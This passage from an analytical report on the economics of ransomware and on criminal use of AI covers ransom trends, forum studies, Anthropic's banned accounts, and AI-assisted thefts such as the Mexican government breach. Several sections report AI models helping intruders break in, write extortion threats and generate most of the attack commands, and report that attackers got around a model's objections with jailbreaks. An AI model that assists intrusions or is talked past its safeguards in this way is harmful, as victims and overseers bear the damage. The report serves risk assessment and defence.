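The two later campaigns are better evidence of a limit that more hacking doesn't remove. In the Oracle campaign, the data was sensitive and the victims generally could not determine what had been stolen. In 2021, many victims in that position would have paid. But Coveware recorded one of the lowest levels of payment in any Cl0p campaign, which it attributes to organisations having learned how little they get for the money. Paying for silence doesn't remove the duty to notify regulators, does little to prevent lawsuits, and may not keep the data private.

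The kind of data stolen also affects whether victims pay. In 2026 Cl0p named about 71 victims of a theft through Windchill, a program for managing product designs, and by late September GuidePoint had confirmed no payments. Another gang, ShinyHunters, also steals data without scrambling files, but the payments GuidePoint traced to it this year averaged about $600,000. According to Hinton, GuidePoint's explanation is that Cl0p had taken mostly engineering files, which put less regulatory pressure on a victim than customers' personal details do.

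### More attacks, but not more money

Ransomware gangs claimed a record number of victims in the third quarter of 2026, according to counts by three firms. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security firm Check Point counted 2,830 victims on the gangs' websites and that GuidePoint counted 2,760. *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks* (Coker, 2026) gives a count of 2,627 from the research firm Comparitech.

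These figures come from criminals' advertising, which leaves out some victims and repeats others. Gangs often remove victims who pay, or never list them, and they also repost old victims and copy names from rivals' sites. Check Point thinks one newcomer, DeadLock, published a batch of older cases in July. Still, these practices would have to have become much more common to explain the 75% year-on-year rise that GuidePoint reported.

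Income has not kept up with the number of claimed victims, which rose by 50% in 2025. Chainalysis traced $820 million in payments for that year, 8% less than the $892 million it now reports for 2024. The fall may not be real, because the company finds more payments as time passes. Its first figure for 2024 was $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million. Even at $900 million, income per claimed victim would have dropped by about a third. Chainalysis quotes Corsin Camichel, who runs a service that tracks the gangs, as saying that attackers are "working harder for diminishing returns", and it puts the share of victims who pay at 28%, possibly the lowest ever.

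Ransomware payments reported to FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crime office, also peaked before the present wave of attacks, at about $1.1 billion in 2023. Financial institutions reported 4,194 incidents and more than $2.1 billion in payments between 2022 and 2024 (FinCEN, 2025).

Negotiators' cases are few, but they show what happens after the break-in. Hinton reports that GuidePoint handled 18 negotiations in the third quarter of 2025 and 29 in the same quarter of 2026. Half of the clients (nine) paid in 2025, but just under 21% (about six) did in 2026. The mean payment among those who paid rose from $240,000 to $321,000. The criminals' average income per negotiation, which is the payment rate multiplied by the mean payment, still fell from $120,000 to about $66,000.

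There are so few cases that the payment rate would change by ten points if three clients had decided differently. GuidePoint says its cases are more severe than average and many of its clients have insurance. The higher mean payment doesn't show that criminals have become better at bargaining. If victims who once paid small sums now refuse, the mean rises even if nobody pays more.

Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) similarly reports that nearly 80% of its cases in the same quarter ended without a payment. The median payment was $400,000 and the mean $1,025,278, so a few very large ransoms made up much of the total. Chainalysis's median for 2025 was about $60,000, probably because its tracing also includes payments from small businesses that don't hire a negotiator.

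The market has begun to look saturated. Check Point found 117 brands with at least one victim in the third quarter, 42 of them new. The ten largest had 49% of the victims, down from 71% in the first quarter. New brands can disappear quickly. One called Orova listed 35 victims in August and two in September. Gangs also attack each other. In September ShinyHunters reportedly broke into Cl0p's website and demanded money and a public apology.

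### Is access the limiting step?

RUSI's commentary argues that AI tools that find software flaws are unlikely to change ransomware significantly, because access to victims does not limit the current business. Criminals already have more potential victims than they can use, and they rarely change a method that works. The commentary argues that turning stolen data into money is harder. Gangs copy whole databases and then lack the time, knowledge or English to find the documents that would frighten the victim most.

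The fall in the price of access supports this view, because the price would be rising if access were scarce. The flat income of 2025 also supports it. But data from the third quarter of 2026 seem at first to contradict it. Beazley Security's *Quarterly Threat Report* (2026), from a firm that investigates attacks on insured companies, found that the share of ransomware cases that began with an exploited flaw in an internet-facing service doubled from 14% to 28%. Reported incidents rose by 38%.

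The doubled share seems to reflect additional attacks rather than criminals swapping one way in for another. For every 100 incidents in the second quarter, there were 138 in the third. If the cases with a known starting point were typical, entries through exposed services rose from 14 to about 39 on that scale, while entries with stolen passwords barely changed, from 67 to 65. This is the pattern one would expect if easier access led to more attacks.

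However, the 14% was unusually low. Beazley's figure was 23% in the third quarter of 2025, as Infosecurity Magazine reported, and 32% in the fourth, according to Beazley Security's *Smash and grab*. So the doubling was partly a return to normal. Beazley Security (2026) explained in its *Quarterly Threat Report* for the second quarter that use of this route rises and falls with the supply of new flaws that criminals can use. The number of publicly disclosed flaws grew by 36% that quarter, but confirmed exploitation grew by only 10%.

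A much larger survey found a change in the opposite direction. Sophos (2026) asked 2,158 technology and security leaders whose organisations had been attacked in the previous year, and only 18% blamed an exploited flaw, down 14 points from the year before. The survey covers a longer period and relies on what victims believe happened, so it doesn't refute Beazley's figure for one recent quarter, but it does make it harder to assume a lasting shift.

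Chainalysis finds that ransom payments tend to rise within about 30 days after access brokers receive unusually large payments. This is only weak evidence that more access produces more income, because ransoms start to rise almost immediately, too soon for newly bought access to be the cause. In cases where Beazley could reconstruct the timing after one common kind of break-in, the extortion began two to three weeks later. Perhaps busy gangs buy more access and collect more ransoms at the same time.

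RUSI's argument seems right about income but too strong about attacks. Easier access probably helped increase attacks in the third quarter, but there is little sign that gangs' income rose in proportion. Gangs may give up if the extra attacks keep failing to make money. Until then, even victims that refuse to pay must rebuild their systems. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover did an estimated £1.9 billion of damage, more than twice the ransoms Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. Developers assessing whether a model would enrich criminals should focus on the steps after the break-in, but they also need to consider the break-in itself if they want to limit damage.

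### When attention costs criminals money

Some attacks succeed but are still bad business for the attackers. In May 2021, an affiliate of the DarkSide group attacked Colonial Pipeline, whose pipeline carries nearly half of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The company shut down the pipeline, drivers queued for petrol, and Colonial paid a ransom of about $4.4 million.

DarkSide quickly announced that its goal was to make money, not to create problems for society, and promised to vet its affiliates' targets in future. Within a week it told affiliates that it had lost its servers and some of its funds and was closing. Several large criminal forums banned advertisements for ransomware, which hindered gangs that had nothing to do with the attack. In June the US Justice Department recovered what was apparently the affiliate's share of Colonial's payment, 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins.

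In the formula's terms, the attack had a payment rate of 100% and a mean payment far above the usual one, but it raised the expected punishment for everyone in the ransomware trade. It did not take exceptional skill. The attacker got in with the password to an old remote-access account that lacked a second login check. In a capability test, the ability to stop a fuel pipeline would count as a sign of a very dangerous attacker. DarkSide's affiliate already had that ability, and the group's leaders wished the affiliate had chosen a less important target.

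Fear of attention does not reliably deter gangs, though, and attention does much less harm to a gang that is already prepared to abandon its name. NetWalker, the highest earner in *A Tale of Two Markets*, targeted hospitals during the first Covid lockdown. In 2024 the BlackCat gang attacked Change Healthcare, which processes medical payments, and disrupted pharmacies across the United States. BlackCat collected $22 million, reportedly cheated its own affiliate of the agreed share, and shut down.

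The risk of arrest also depends on where the criminals live, and some governments tolerate them. In September 2026, Dutch police arrested a 24-year-old suspect linked to ShinyHunters, and Spanish and German police broke up a gang called KillSec, whose suspected main operator was 16. Earlier that year, police took down the infrastructure of StealC, a program that steals passwords, but they announced no arrests, and its operator was selling a new version within four days.

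## Which criminals gain from AI

Developers who test their models on novices are usually worried that AI will turn unskilled people into capable criminals. AI could also increase crime by helping existing criminals, either by saving time for skilled hackers or by assisting fraudsters who never needed to hack. Evidence up to the end of 2025 pointed mostly to these two effects. Cases from 2026 show individuals and small groups using AI to do in hours what once took a team, although some of these people were already experienced criminals.

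### What criminals wrote on open forums

Many cybercriminals meet on online forums, where they trade tools, ask for help and show off. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, used a University of Cambridge archive of these forums to see what changed after ChatGPT appeared. They searched for words such as "Claude", "prompt" and "AI" and collected 97,895 threads that began between November 2022 and December 2025.

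The researchers read 3,203 of the threads closely. They drew 300 at random and another 300 from across the topics a computer program had identified. An AI model had flagged the other 2,603 as being about "vibe coding", which means describing a program in ordinary words and letting a model write the code. One researcher also read more than 20,000 other discussions.

The study's title refers to two possible futures. In the first, one person buys an AI "crime gang in a box" that does the work of many specialists. In the second, chatbots make coding a bit easier but the criminal business stays much the same. The forums looked more like the second, and Hughes and colleagues thought even that description might overstate the change so far.

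Newcomers in particular seemed to get little from AI. They could already buy or copy programs that other criminals had written and tested, and use them without understanding how they worked. Several forum users pointed out that when a chatbot's program fails, working out why takes knowledge that newcomers lack. When one user posted a method for disguising malicious software with a chatbot's help, another replied that such malware would be very easy to defend against.

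Novice criminals can already buy cheap programs that work, so a trial that compares an AI model with a search engine may overstate how much the model would help them.

Experienced programmers were more positive. They used chatbots to explain error messages and write routine code, as they had once used question-and-answer websites. But most of the success stories came from their day jobs or hobbies, and their estimates of the time they saved may also be wrong. Hughes and colleagues cite a study from early 2025 in which software developers expected AI to speed them up but took 19% longer with it. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may be no better at judging their own productivity.

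Chatbots made for criminals got plenty of attention but apparently little use. Most posts about WormGPT and its rivals were requests for free access or speculation about the future of hacking. When one of these products shut down, people who said they were its developers admitted that it was just ChatGPT without restrictions and anyone could get the same results elsewhere.

Newcomers may have gained so little partly because safeguards were working. From late 2024, forum users complained that jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules) had become hard to find and usually stopped working within a week. Models that people could run on their own computers didn't have this problem, but they were slower and less capable. The forum evidence therefore doesn't show that novices are harmless or that developers can drop the safeguards.

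Another reason is social, since many newcomers join a forum for company and reputation, and they showed little interest in learning to hack from a chatbot.

### Why 97.3% is not a measure of non-use

To find discussions of vibe coding, the researchers had a small AI model sort all 97,895 threads into four categories about vibe coding and "vibe hacking", or into "other". It labelled 95,292 threads (97.3%) "other". This figure is easy to misread, because "other" covers every topic outside those four categories.

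The 97.3% of threads labelled "other" can still include criminal uses of AI, so the figure isn't the share of criminals, or of threads, with no use for AI. For example, a thread in which a romance scammer describes using ChatGPT to write to victims is correctly labelled "other" because it isn't about vibe coding. The search also picked up any thread in which a single post contained a word such as "model", so some threads may have had almost nothing to do with AI. Hughes and colleagues read their random samples and found uses of AI that were far more common than vibe coding but entirely missing from the 2,603 threads the model had picked out.

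The smaller categories are no more reliable. The 106 threads that the model labelled as being about people whom AI had helped past an obstacle are not a reliable count of successful novices. The researchers found that the model had almost always chosen the wrong one of the four labels, and that about a fifth of the threads it had picked out were irrelevant. They drew their conclusions about newcomers from reading the threads, and none of these percentages can confirm or refute those conclusions.

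### Where AI clearly helped

AI made the most difference to people who already produced large amounts of low-quality content. Some forum members fill websites with text, push them up Google's rankings and earn money from advertisements. From 2024 they complained that their income was falling, partly because people were asking chatbots instead of searching and partly because Google had begun showing AI summaries above its results. They responded by using AI to produce more pages. Others sold AI-written e-books or ran fake social media accounts, sometimes for a few hundred dollars a week. Even these schemes took a lot of copying, pasting and editing by hand.

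Romance scammers used AI to write messages, create pictures and clone voices. One said he answered victims with voice messages in a cloned voice and saved faked video calls for the most suspicious. A scammer like this is probably limited by the time he spends on each victim, which AI reduces.

But some scammers believed AI was also taking business away from them, because some lonely people were turning to chatbots for romance and others had become warier of anyone they met online. One seller of sexual chats was advised to advertise that the woman in the pictures was real and to charge more for it. Dupont and colleagues, whose forum study comes next, however, mention early evidence from Chainalysis that AI makes online scams larger and more profitable. Both accounts could be true if a few well-run operations are earning more while many small ones earn less.

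Hughes and colleagues were more worried about harassment than hacking. In 2023 one forum user was selling fake nude pictures of real women for $1 each, or $75 for 90. The buyer needs no skill and expects no income, so he or she fits neither the profile of the novice hacker nor that of the profit-driven criminal.

### Forums with more expert members

Dupont and colleagues looked at a smaller set of conversations from January to July 2025, including some from forums that vet their members. The security company Flare searched its archive and found 12,707 threads. The researchers read a summary of each and kept 163, which contained 2,264 messages from 1,661 people. They left out discussions of sexual images, AI investment schemes and long lists of free tools, so their study provides little evidence about some of the uses that Hughes and colleagues found to be common.

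Of the conversations, 39.9% were rated technically basic, 28.2% intermediate and 31.9% advanced. Each rating applies to a whole conversation, which may have included both a beginner and an expert.

The more expert participants had more ambitious ideas, such as chatbots that would let a fraudster rehearse a phone call, assistants for scam call centres, and AI agents that would negotiate with ransomware victims unsupervised. The ideas for fraud seemed more promising than those for writing malicious software, which matches the Cambridge findings. The conversations mentioned 27 criminal AI products, but 21 of them came up only once or twice, and some were themselves scams.

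Criminals also had worries that ordinary customers don't. They assumed that OpenAI and Anthropic passed information to the police, and suspected that tools made for criminals might be police traps or steal from their users. Dupont and colleagues concluded that AI was still at the stage of "experimental curiosity" among cybercriminals in the first half of 2025.

We should be careful about taking forum users' scepticism at face value. One programmer who argued that good malicious software still needs a human expert added that he was probably just trying to protect his job. Some other contributors may have been undercover analysts.

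Criminals with a method that works also have good reason not to share it. Hughes and colleagues reply that if AI were transforming cybercrime, somebody would be selling guides and tools, and they found hardly any for sale. This argument is strong for newcomers, because they ask for help in public and other people make money by answering, but weaker for a ransomware crew that earns more by keeping its methods secret.

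### What 832 banned accounts show

AI companies can see some of what the quieter criminals do. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers included only the banned accounts for which they had enough detail to match the user's activities to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of attackers' methods.

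They gave each account a score out of 100, made up of three parts:

- *Threat*, up to 35 points, covers how clear the user's bad intentions were, how skilled the user seemed, and what the user did to avoid detection.
- *Vulnerability*, also up to 35, covers how far the model could help with the harm, with more points for tools that can act on their own.
- *Impact*, up to 30, covers the actual or possible consequences.

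The share of accounts scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Guru and colleagues add the three parts because multiplying them could lead the company to ignore someone it ought to worry about. Suppose a user with obvious criminal intent builds working malware, but there is no known victim. The account might score 30 for threat, 30 for vulnerability and zero for impact. Multiplying would give zero, while adding gives 60. Adding makes sense for deciding which accounts to investigate, but it also lets average scores rise without any increase in successful attacks.

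The scores could have risen for other reasons too. The models improved during the year, so some accounts may have received more points for the same request. Guru and colleagues also acknowledge that Anthropic may have become better at detecting dangerous users. Anthropic found about one higher-risk account for every two low-risk ones in the first half of the year, and about five for every four in the second. If users' behaviour hadn't changed, Anthropic's chance of catching a higher-risk user, relative to its chance of catching a low-risk one, would have had to become two and a half times as high. That is possible, but it would be a large change for better detection alone to produce.

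Users' requests shifted slightly in the same direction. In the second half of the year, requests to build tools fell by 12%, while requests for help finding accounts inside a network rose by 8.9%. Most users still wanted help with preparation, and 560 of the 832 used Claude to write malicious software. Only 54 used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network. Those 54 had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts.

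### Does skill still matter?

In the analysis, a user's technical skill was only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, which means differences in skill account for only about 8% of the variation in the rest of the score. Guru and colleagues take this as evidence that skill is a weak predictor of how much uplift an attacker gets.

I don't think the number can support that much.

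The score doesn't measure uplift, which would require comparing what people did with Claude to what they could have done without it. Claude graded each user's skill from their prompts and use of tools, and an expert who delegates everything may write prompts as simple as a beginner's. Misgrading like this makes any correlation look weaker.

The choice of accounts probably weakens the apparent link with skill further. An unskilled user had to do something fairly alarming to end up among the 832, so the many unskilled users who got nowhere are mostly missing. Including them might make skill look much more important.

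Guru and colleagues do have more direct evidence for the novice theory. In the second half of the year, they saw more people of low and middling skill using Claude during live break-ins, whereas earlier such people had mostly used it to prepare. We still can't tell from this how many such people there are or how many of them succeeded.

### Extortion with an AI assistant

In August 2025 Anthropic described someone who had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and emergency services, and had demanded ransoms that sometimes exceeded $500,000. Claude helped with the break-ins, analysed the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand, and wrote the threats. According to RUSI's commentary, ransomware gangs have difficulty finding the valuable material in stolen data, so help with this may matter more to their income than faster hacking.

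The same report described a ransomware seller who charged $400 to $1,200 for a package and who, in Anthropic's view, could not have built it without Claude. This is probably the best example from 2025 of an unskilled person gaining a criminal ability from AI. The seller's customers gained much less, because they could already buy ready-made ransomware from others.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Its main criminal case concerns several people whom Anthropic suspects of working with the data-theft gang ShinyHunters. One of them, a French speaker, searched 1.8 million phone apps for access keys that developers had accidentally left in them. Another broke into a software supplier and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In one operation, AI agents did nearly all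 the work of collecting login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours. In another, an intruder went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

The ShinyHunters case supports a narrower claim than Anthropic's conclusion that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers". The criminals often didn't understand the systems they had entered and let the AI work them out, so they needed less specialist knowledge for each victim. But they weren't beginners, even if the French speaker carelessly left his own servers exposed. They ran a search across ten rented servers, had customers for stolen data and knew how to extort a company.

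In another case, a Russian-speaking criminal had broken into hotel booking and financial companies and demanded between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for one victim's data. This person then attacked about thirty AI companies in four days, repeating one successful method with small changes. They were trying to get access to an unreleased Claude model, but failed.

Criminals can also profit from AI without using it to attack anyone. They can resell stolen access to a commercial model, or use it to run attacks that the account's owner pays for and appears to have carried out. One group sold what it called cheap access to Claude, secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model, and stole their real Claude logins.

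Humans still chose the targets and decided how to make money from what they stole. Anthropic argues that AI lowers an attacker's costs while leaving the possible payoff about the same, so more victims become worth attacking, as Florêncio and Herley's argument would predict. More victims could become worth attacking even if no one new turned to crime.

The company says these cases "aren't typical misuse". It chose the most notable and novel ones, so they are good evidence of what some criminals can now do, but not of how many are doing it.

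### The theft of Mexican government records

Outsiders have been able to examine one large case in more detail. Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, somebody broke into nine Mexican government bodies with the help of Claude and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Israeli security firm Gambit Security found the attacker's conversations with the models. Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March April 2026* (2026) classes the attack as financially motivated crime and contrasts it with an earlier espionage case that only Anthropic could observe.

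According to Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026), the attacker had Claude look for weaknesses in government networks, write programs to exploit them and find ways to automate the theft. SC Media puts the number of weaknesses at 20. Claude objected to some requests, but the attacker got around its objections.

Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) reports that AI generated about 75% of the commands the attacker ran on the victims' systems. This figure measures how much of the work the attacker delegated, which is different from uplift. It would be the same for an expert who chose to delegate three quarters of the commands and a beginner who couldn't have written any of them.

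Some basic facts are in dispute. Mexico's tax authority and electoral institute dismissed the reports of a breach. Check Point Research describes a single operator, while Live Science's *Hackers used AI to steal hundreds of millions of Mexican government* describes a small group. The stolen data reportedly included 195 million taxpayer records, but Mexico has only about 130 million people, so either fewer individuals were affected or many of the records belong to companies or the dead.

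Latin Times reports that the researchers don't believe the attacker worked for a foreign government. The operation seems to have continued after it was publicized. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, links it to a group of attackers who were still active in June 2026.

### How much ransomware involves AI?

The widely repeated claim that AI is behind 80% of ransomware attacks comes from a 2025 working paper by Michael Siegel and colleagues at MIT's Sloan School of Management, written with the security company Safe Security. They examined about 2,800 ransomware incidents and attributed 80.83% of those in 2024 to criminals who used AI.

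The paper therefore counted every attack by groups that its authors believed used AI, whether or not an investigator had found that AI played a part in the attack. By this method, if a gang once used a chatbot to translate an email, every attack it carried out that year would count as an AI attack.

Even the paper's list of groups was doubtful. The security researcher Kevin Beaumont objected that the paper described almost every major ransomware group as using AI without giving evidence, and that it included Emotet, a criminal operation that had long since disappeared. MIT took the paper off its website. Dupont and colleagues cite the episode as an example of how people exaggerate AI's effect on crime. Anyone relying on a later figure of 84% would also need to check whether somebody found AI in those attacks or only assumed that the attackers used it.

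Reports about particular gangs are more informative. The security firm EclecticIQ reported in July 2025 that a new ransomware supplier called GLOBAL GROUP was offering its affiliates an AI negotiating tool, so that those who spoke poor English could deal with victims. The offer shows what the supplier thinks affiliates want, but it would take figures on actual ransoms to show that the tool gets more victims to pay.

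### Why the sources seem to disagree

The forum studies describe criminals who are disappointed with AI, while Anthropic describes a rapid increase in danger. Most of the disagreement comes from when the researchers collected their data and which criminals they could observe.

| Evidence | Period | Who is in it | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hughes and colleagues | November 2022 to December 2025 | People who post on open forums | Private groups and people who keep their methods secret |
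| Dupont and colleagues | January to July 2025 | Members of 21 forums, some of them selective | People who keep their methods secret |
| Guru and colleagues | March 2025 to March 2026 | Banned users whose activity Anthropic could describe in detail | Users it didn't catch, users of other models, and criminals who don't use AI |
| Anthropic | December 2025 to August 2026 | The company's most notable cases | Ordinary misuse |
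| Mexican breach | December 2025 to February 2026 | An attacker who left records exposed | More careful attackers |

The 832 accounts can't be used to estimate what share of cybercriminals benefit from AI, because nobody knows how many criminals used Claude without Anthropic noticing, or how many tried it and gave up. The forums include plenty of people who tried AI and gave up, but few of the professionals who would gain the most from it and have the least reason to talk about it. A beginner on a forum can therefore find AI unimpressive while a ShinyHunters associate uses a team of AI agents.

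There is still very little evidence about what criminals could do with the most capable models. Both forum studies ended before any 2026 models came out, and Dupont and colleagues finished collecting data in July 2025. Their finding that newcomers gained little was well supported for that period, but it doesn't show whether newcomers still gain little. The Mexican attacker used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. Even Anthropic's September report found no cyberattacks that used its Fable or Mythos models, which have stronger safeguards against hacking.

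The best-supported view so far is that AI helps fraudsters produce more and helps some experienced intruders work much faster and attack more victims. The evidence that it turns beginners into capable hackers is weaker, though it grew during 2026. Check Point counted 42 new ransomware brands in the third quarter, which could reflect an influx of beginners or existing criminals using new names. Repeating the Cambridge study on threads from 2026 would help clarify this, as would court records showing whether the people arrested had previous experience.

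AI might also turn skilled programmers into criminals by putting them out of work, which no test of a model would detect. In 2025, forum discussions about AI and unemployment increased sharply, and freelance programmers complained that they could no longer find clients. Hughes and colleagues suggest that layoffs could push trained developers into fraud and cybercrime, and that this may be AI's most important effect on the field. So far this is a worry on the forums and a hypothesis among researchers, and nobody has counted how many programmers have turned to crime.

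## Hackers who work for states or with their tolerance

State proxies are non-state hackers and firms that a government directs, pays, supports or knowingly tolerates. A government can change the income, costs and risk of arrest that a profit-driven criminal weighs. It can pay for stolen emails that have no ransom value, supply tools and training, and refuse to arrest the hacker.

### From government office to tolerated gang

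More than 30 countries are pursuing the ability to attack computers abroad, and they rely partly on people outside their intelligence services, according to Maurer (2018), in *Cyber Proxies and Their Implications for Liberal Democracies*. Maurer's book *Cyber Mercenaries*, from the same year, sorts these relationships by how closely the government controls the hacker. Mannan (2020), in *Projecting Power*, and Weber (2018), in *States and Their Proxies in Cyber Operations*, describe its three types:

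- *Delegation*: the government gives a proxy tasks and keeps effective control. American contractors need security clearances, may not work remotely, and sometimes share a building with the officials they serve.
- *Orchestration*: the government gives money or other support to a group that already shares its aims. Iran has done this since 2012 with students who had previously hacked independently.
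- *Sanctioning*: the government knows about the hacking and lets it happen. (The word means permission here, not economic penalties.) In 2007 a pro-Russian youth movement knocked Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites offline, and the Russian authorities chose to overlook it.

Proxies do not include officers in a military or intelligence unit, who are part of the state, or criminals whom their government would arrest if it could.

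A government can move between tolerating, supporting and directing hackers. In Maurer's account, China mostly tolerated its hackers until 2003, supported them for the next decade, and has mostly directed them since Xi Jinping took power in 2013. Russia can quickly enlist hackers it previously only tolerated, as it did during its war with Georgia in 2008. An accurate profile of a Russian gang could therefore be out of date within a week of a war starting.

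### Contractors with a second income

The best inside view of a hacking contractor comes from i-Soon, a Chinese company whose internal files appeared online in February 2024. SentinelOne's *Unmasking I-Soon* describes a competitive market in which private firms hack for government customers, although SentinelOne had not yet established that the files were genuine. A year later, American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. The U.S. Department of Justice's *10 Chinese Nationals Charged With Large-Scale Hacking Of U.S. And International Victims* alleges that between about 2016 and 2023, i-Soon worked for at least 43 bureaus of China's state security and police ministries and charged roughly $10,000 to $75,000 for each email inbox it broke into.

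Some of those break-ins were commissioned, which is delegation in Maurer's sense. But the prosecutors also say that i-Soon stole data on its own initiative and then looked for a bureau to buy it. In those cases the company behaved more like an access broker with government offices as customers. According to the leaked files, i-Soon hoped to sell Vietnamese traffic data in Yunnan, a Chinese province on the Vietnamese border.

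The company was hardly an elite unit. Its employees complained about low pay, and most had vocational qualifications rather than university degrees.

The hackers whom security firms call APT41 also stole for their own profit. In 2020, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Seven International Cyber Defendants, Including “Apt41” Actors, Charged* announced charges against five Chinese men over break-ins at more than 100 companies and other organisations. The alleged victims included foreign governments and democracy activists in Hong Kong. Prosecutors say the men also stole and sold video game currency, secretly used victims' computers to generate cryptocurrency, and attacked an anti-poverty charity with ransomware.

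The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Cybercrime Moonlighting* reports that FireEye, a security firm, found that the group kept two work schedules, one for the state and one after hours. FireEye took the moonlighting as a sign that the hackers were contractors rather than soldiers or full-time officials. Google Cloud still wrote in 2024 that the group's crimes for profit "may be outside of state control". If so, the same person can work for a government during the day and steal for profit in the evening, and Maurer's types describe operations better than people.

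An Iranian group known as Pioneer Kitten combined spying with crime in a single break-in. It broke into networks to spy and then worked with ransomware gangs, according to the American Hospital Association's *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on U.S. Organizations* (2024). The US cyber defence agency CISA (2024) reported that the FBI had linked it to both the Iranian government and an Iranian technology company. The group's targets included American schools, hospitals and local governments, according to CISA's *Iran-based Cyber Actors Enabling Ransomware Attacks on US Organizations* (2024).

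Pioneer Kitten took a share of the proceeds from affiliates of three gangs, including BlackCat. SC Media's *Iran-backed hackers partner with ransomware gangs, CISA advisory warns* reports that the group seems to have done this without its government's knowledge, and that it hid its Iranian origins from the affiliates. If so, Iran supported the group's spying but did not even tolerate its ransomware work. An investigator at one of these hospitals could easily have mistaken the attack for ordinary crime.

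The same hackers had earlier run a campaign called Pay2Key, in which they published victims' data as an extortion gang would. The FBI does not believe they were after ransoms, according to the advisory on the website of its internet crime centre, IC3. So using an extortion gang's methods doesn't prove that an attacker wants money.

The leaked chats of the Conti gang suggest a looser connection with Russia. Conti declared its support for the Russian government the day after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, and somebody leaked its records within days. In one exchange from 2021, members discussed getting files from a journalist investigating the poisoning of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, and they mentioned the FSB, Russia's domestic security service. Some members may have done favours for officials, or hoped to, but the chats do not show that the FSB ran the gang, which made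 its money from ransoms. Conti may have declared its support out of patriotism or to please people who had the power to arrest its members.

### A government that steals for revenue

The North Korean state itself wants the money from hacking. In 2016 hackers with close links to the country tried to steal nearly $1 billion from Bangladesh's central bank. They spent months inside the bank's network learning its routines and got away with $81 million. One of the accused worked for Chosun Expo, which Mannan describes as a government front that also sold software services to ordinary customers. A manager supervised the staff, and a political attaché monitored them.

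The sums have grown since. Chainalysis attributed about $2 billion of cryptocurrency thefts in 2025 to North Korean hackers, including roughly $1.5 billion from a single exchange, Bybit. The total was more than twice the ransom payments the firm traced worldwide that year, so North Korean hackers probably took more than all ransomware gangs combined.

North Korea also earns money from people who take remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) cites an FBI estimate that this brings in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. The workers it describes used Claude to invent work histories, prepare for interviews and do the work once hired. About 80% of their use was consistent with already having a job. They seemed unable to write basic code or professional English without help.

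North Korea used to spend years training such workers, which limited how many it could deploy. Anthropic argues that AI has removed this bottleneck. The company did not count how many extra workers got jobs, and the scheme still works only if employers fail to notice a false identity. But if the argument is roughly right, AI has helped a state make up for a shortage of skilled people.

No test of hacking ability would have detected this help. Building the visible parts of websites made up 61% of the activity and interview preparation another 10%, and millions of honest users ask for help with the same tasks.

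### What a government's backing is worth

The earlier formula for a ransomware gang's profit needs some changes for a state proxy:

expected gain = income from victims + payment from the state − costs the state doesn't cover − expected punishment − cost of being discovered

When a state pays, hackers can profit from victims who would not be worth attacking for ransom. i-Soon's alleged victims included a New York newspaper opposed to the Chinese Communist Party, a human rights group in Texas and a religious leader living abroad, none of them an obvious source of a large ransom. If a break-in costs $8,000 (an invented figure) and yields no ransom, a gang loses that money, but at i-Soon's top price of $75,000 the same break-in makes a profit of $67,000.

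Protection from arrest makes much more difference to shocking crimes than to routine ones. The invented ransomware crew from earlier made $1 million in three months before allowing for punishment, and its 2% chance of arrest was equivalent to losing $100,000. A guarantee of safety would therefore raise its profit by only about a ninth. If attacking hospitals brought in the same income but raised the chance of arrest to 20%, the expected punishment would be equivalent to losing $1 million, which would eliminate the profit. With protection, hospitals would be as profitable as any other victim.

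This protection usually has conditions. Mannan quotes an expert on Russian cybercrime who says the security services monitor fraudsters but don't care as long as the victims are abroad. The protection also doesn't extend abroad. When American prosecutors announced the APT41 charges, the five Chinese hackers were still free in China, but Malaysian police had arrested two businessmen accused of profiting from the break-ins.

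Secrecy matters more to spies than to extortionists, who have to contact their victims to get paid. A spy who is discovered loses access to the victim's systems and may embarrass a government. Crime on the side puts secrecy at risk. When Pioneer Kitten let an affiliate encrypt a hospital's files, for example, it probably ended any spying it was doing there.

Some state-backed attacks, such as one meant to punish Estonia for moving a statue, don't need to make money, so Florêncio and Herley's argument that large-scale attacks must pay for themselves doesn't apply to them. But governments also have to choose among targets, because their budgets and numbers of hackers are limited.

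### Why one scale is not enough

The cases above don't fit on a single scale from "low-skilled" to "well-resourced state", which is how many developers describe cyberattackers. RAND's five tiers of thief follow a similar order.

| Attacker | Government's role | Main reward | What a single scale misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-Soon | Customer | Fees for stolen data | Modestly qualified staff with a state's targets |
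| APT41 | Apparent customer, and perhaps tolerant of the crime | Fees and theft | Motives that change with the time of day |
| Pioneer Kitten | Supports the spying, apparently unaware of the ransomware | A share of ransoms | Criminals using a spy's access |
| Conti | Tolerates | Ransoms | Protection from arrest |
| North Korean remote workers | Organises the scheme | Salaries | A state operation whose workers have few skills |

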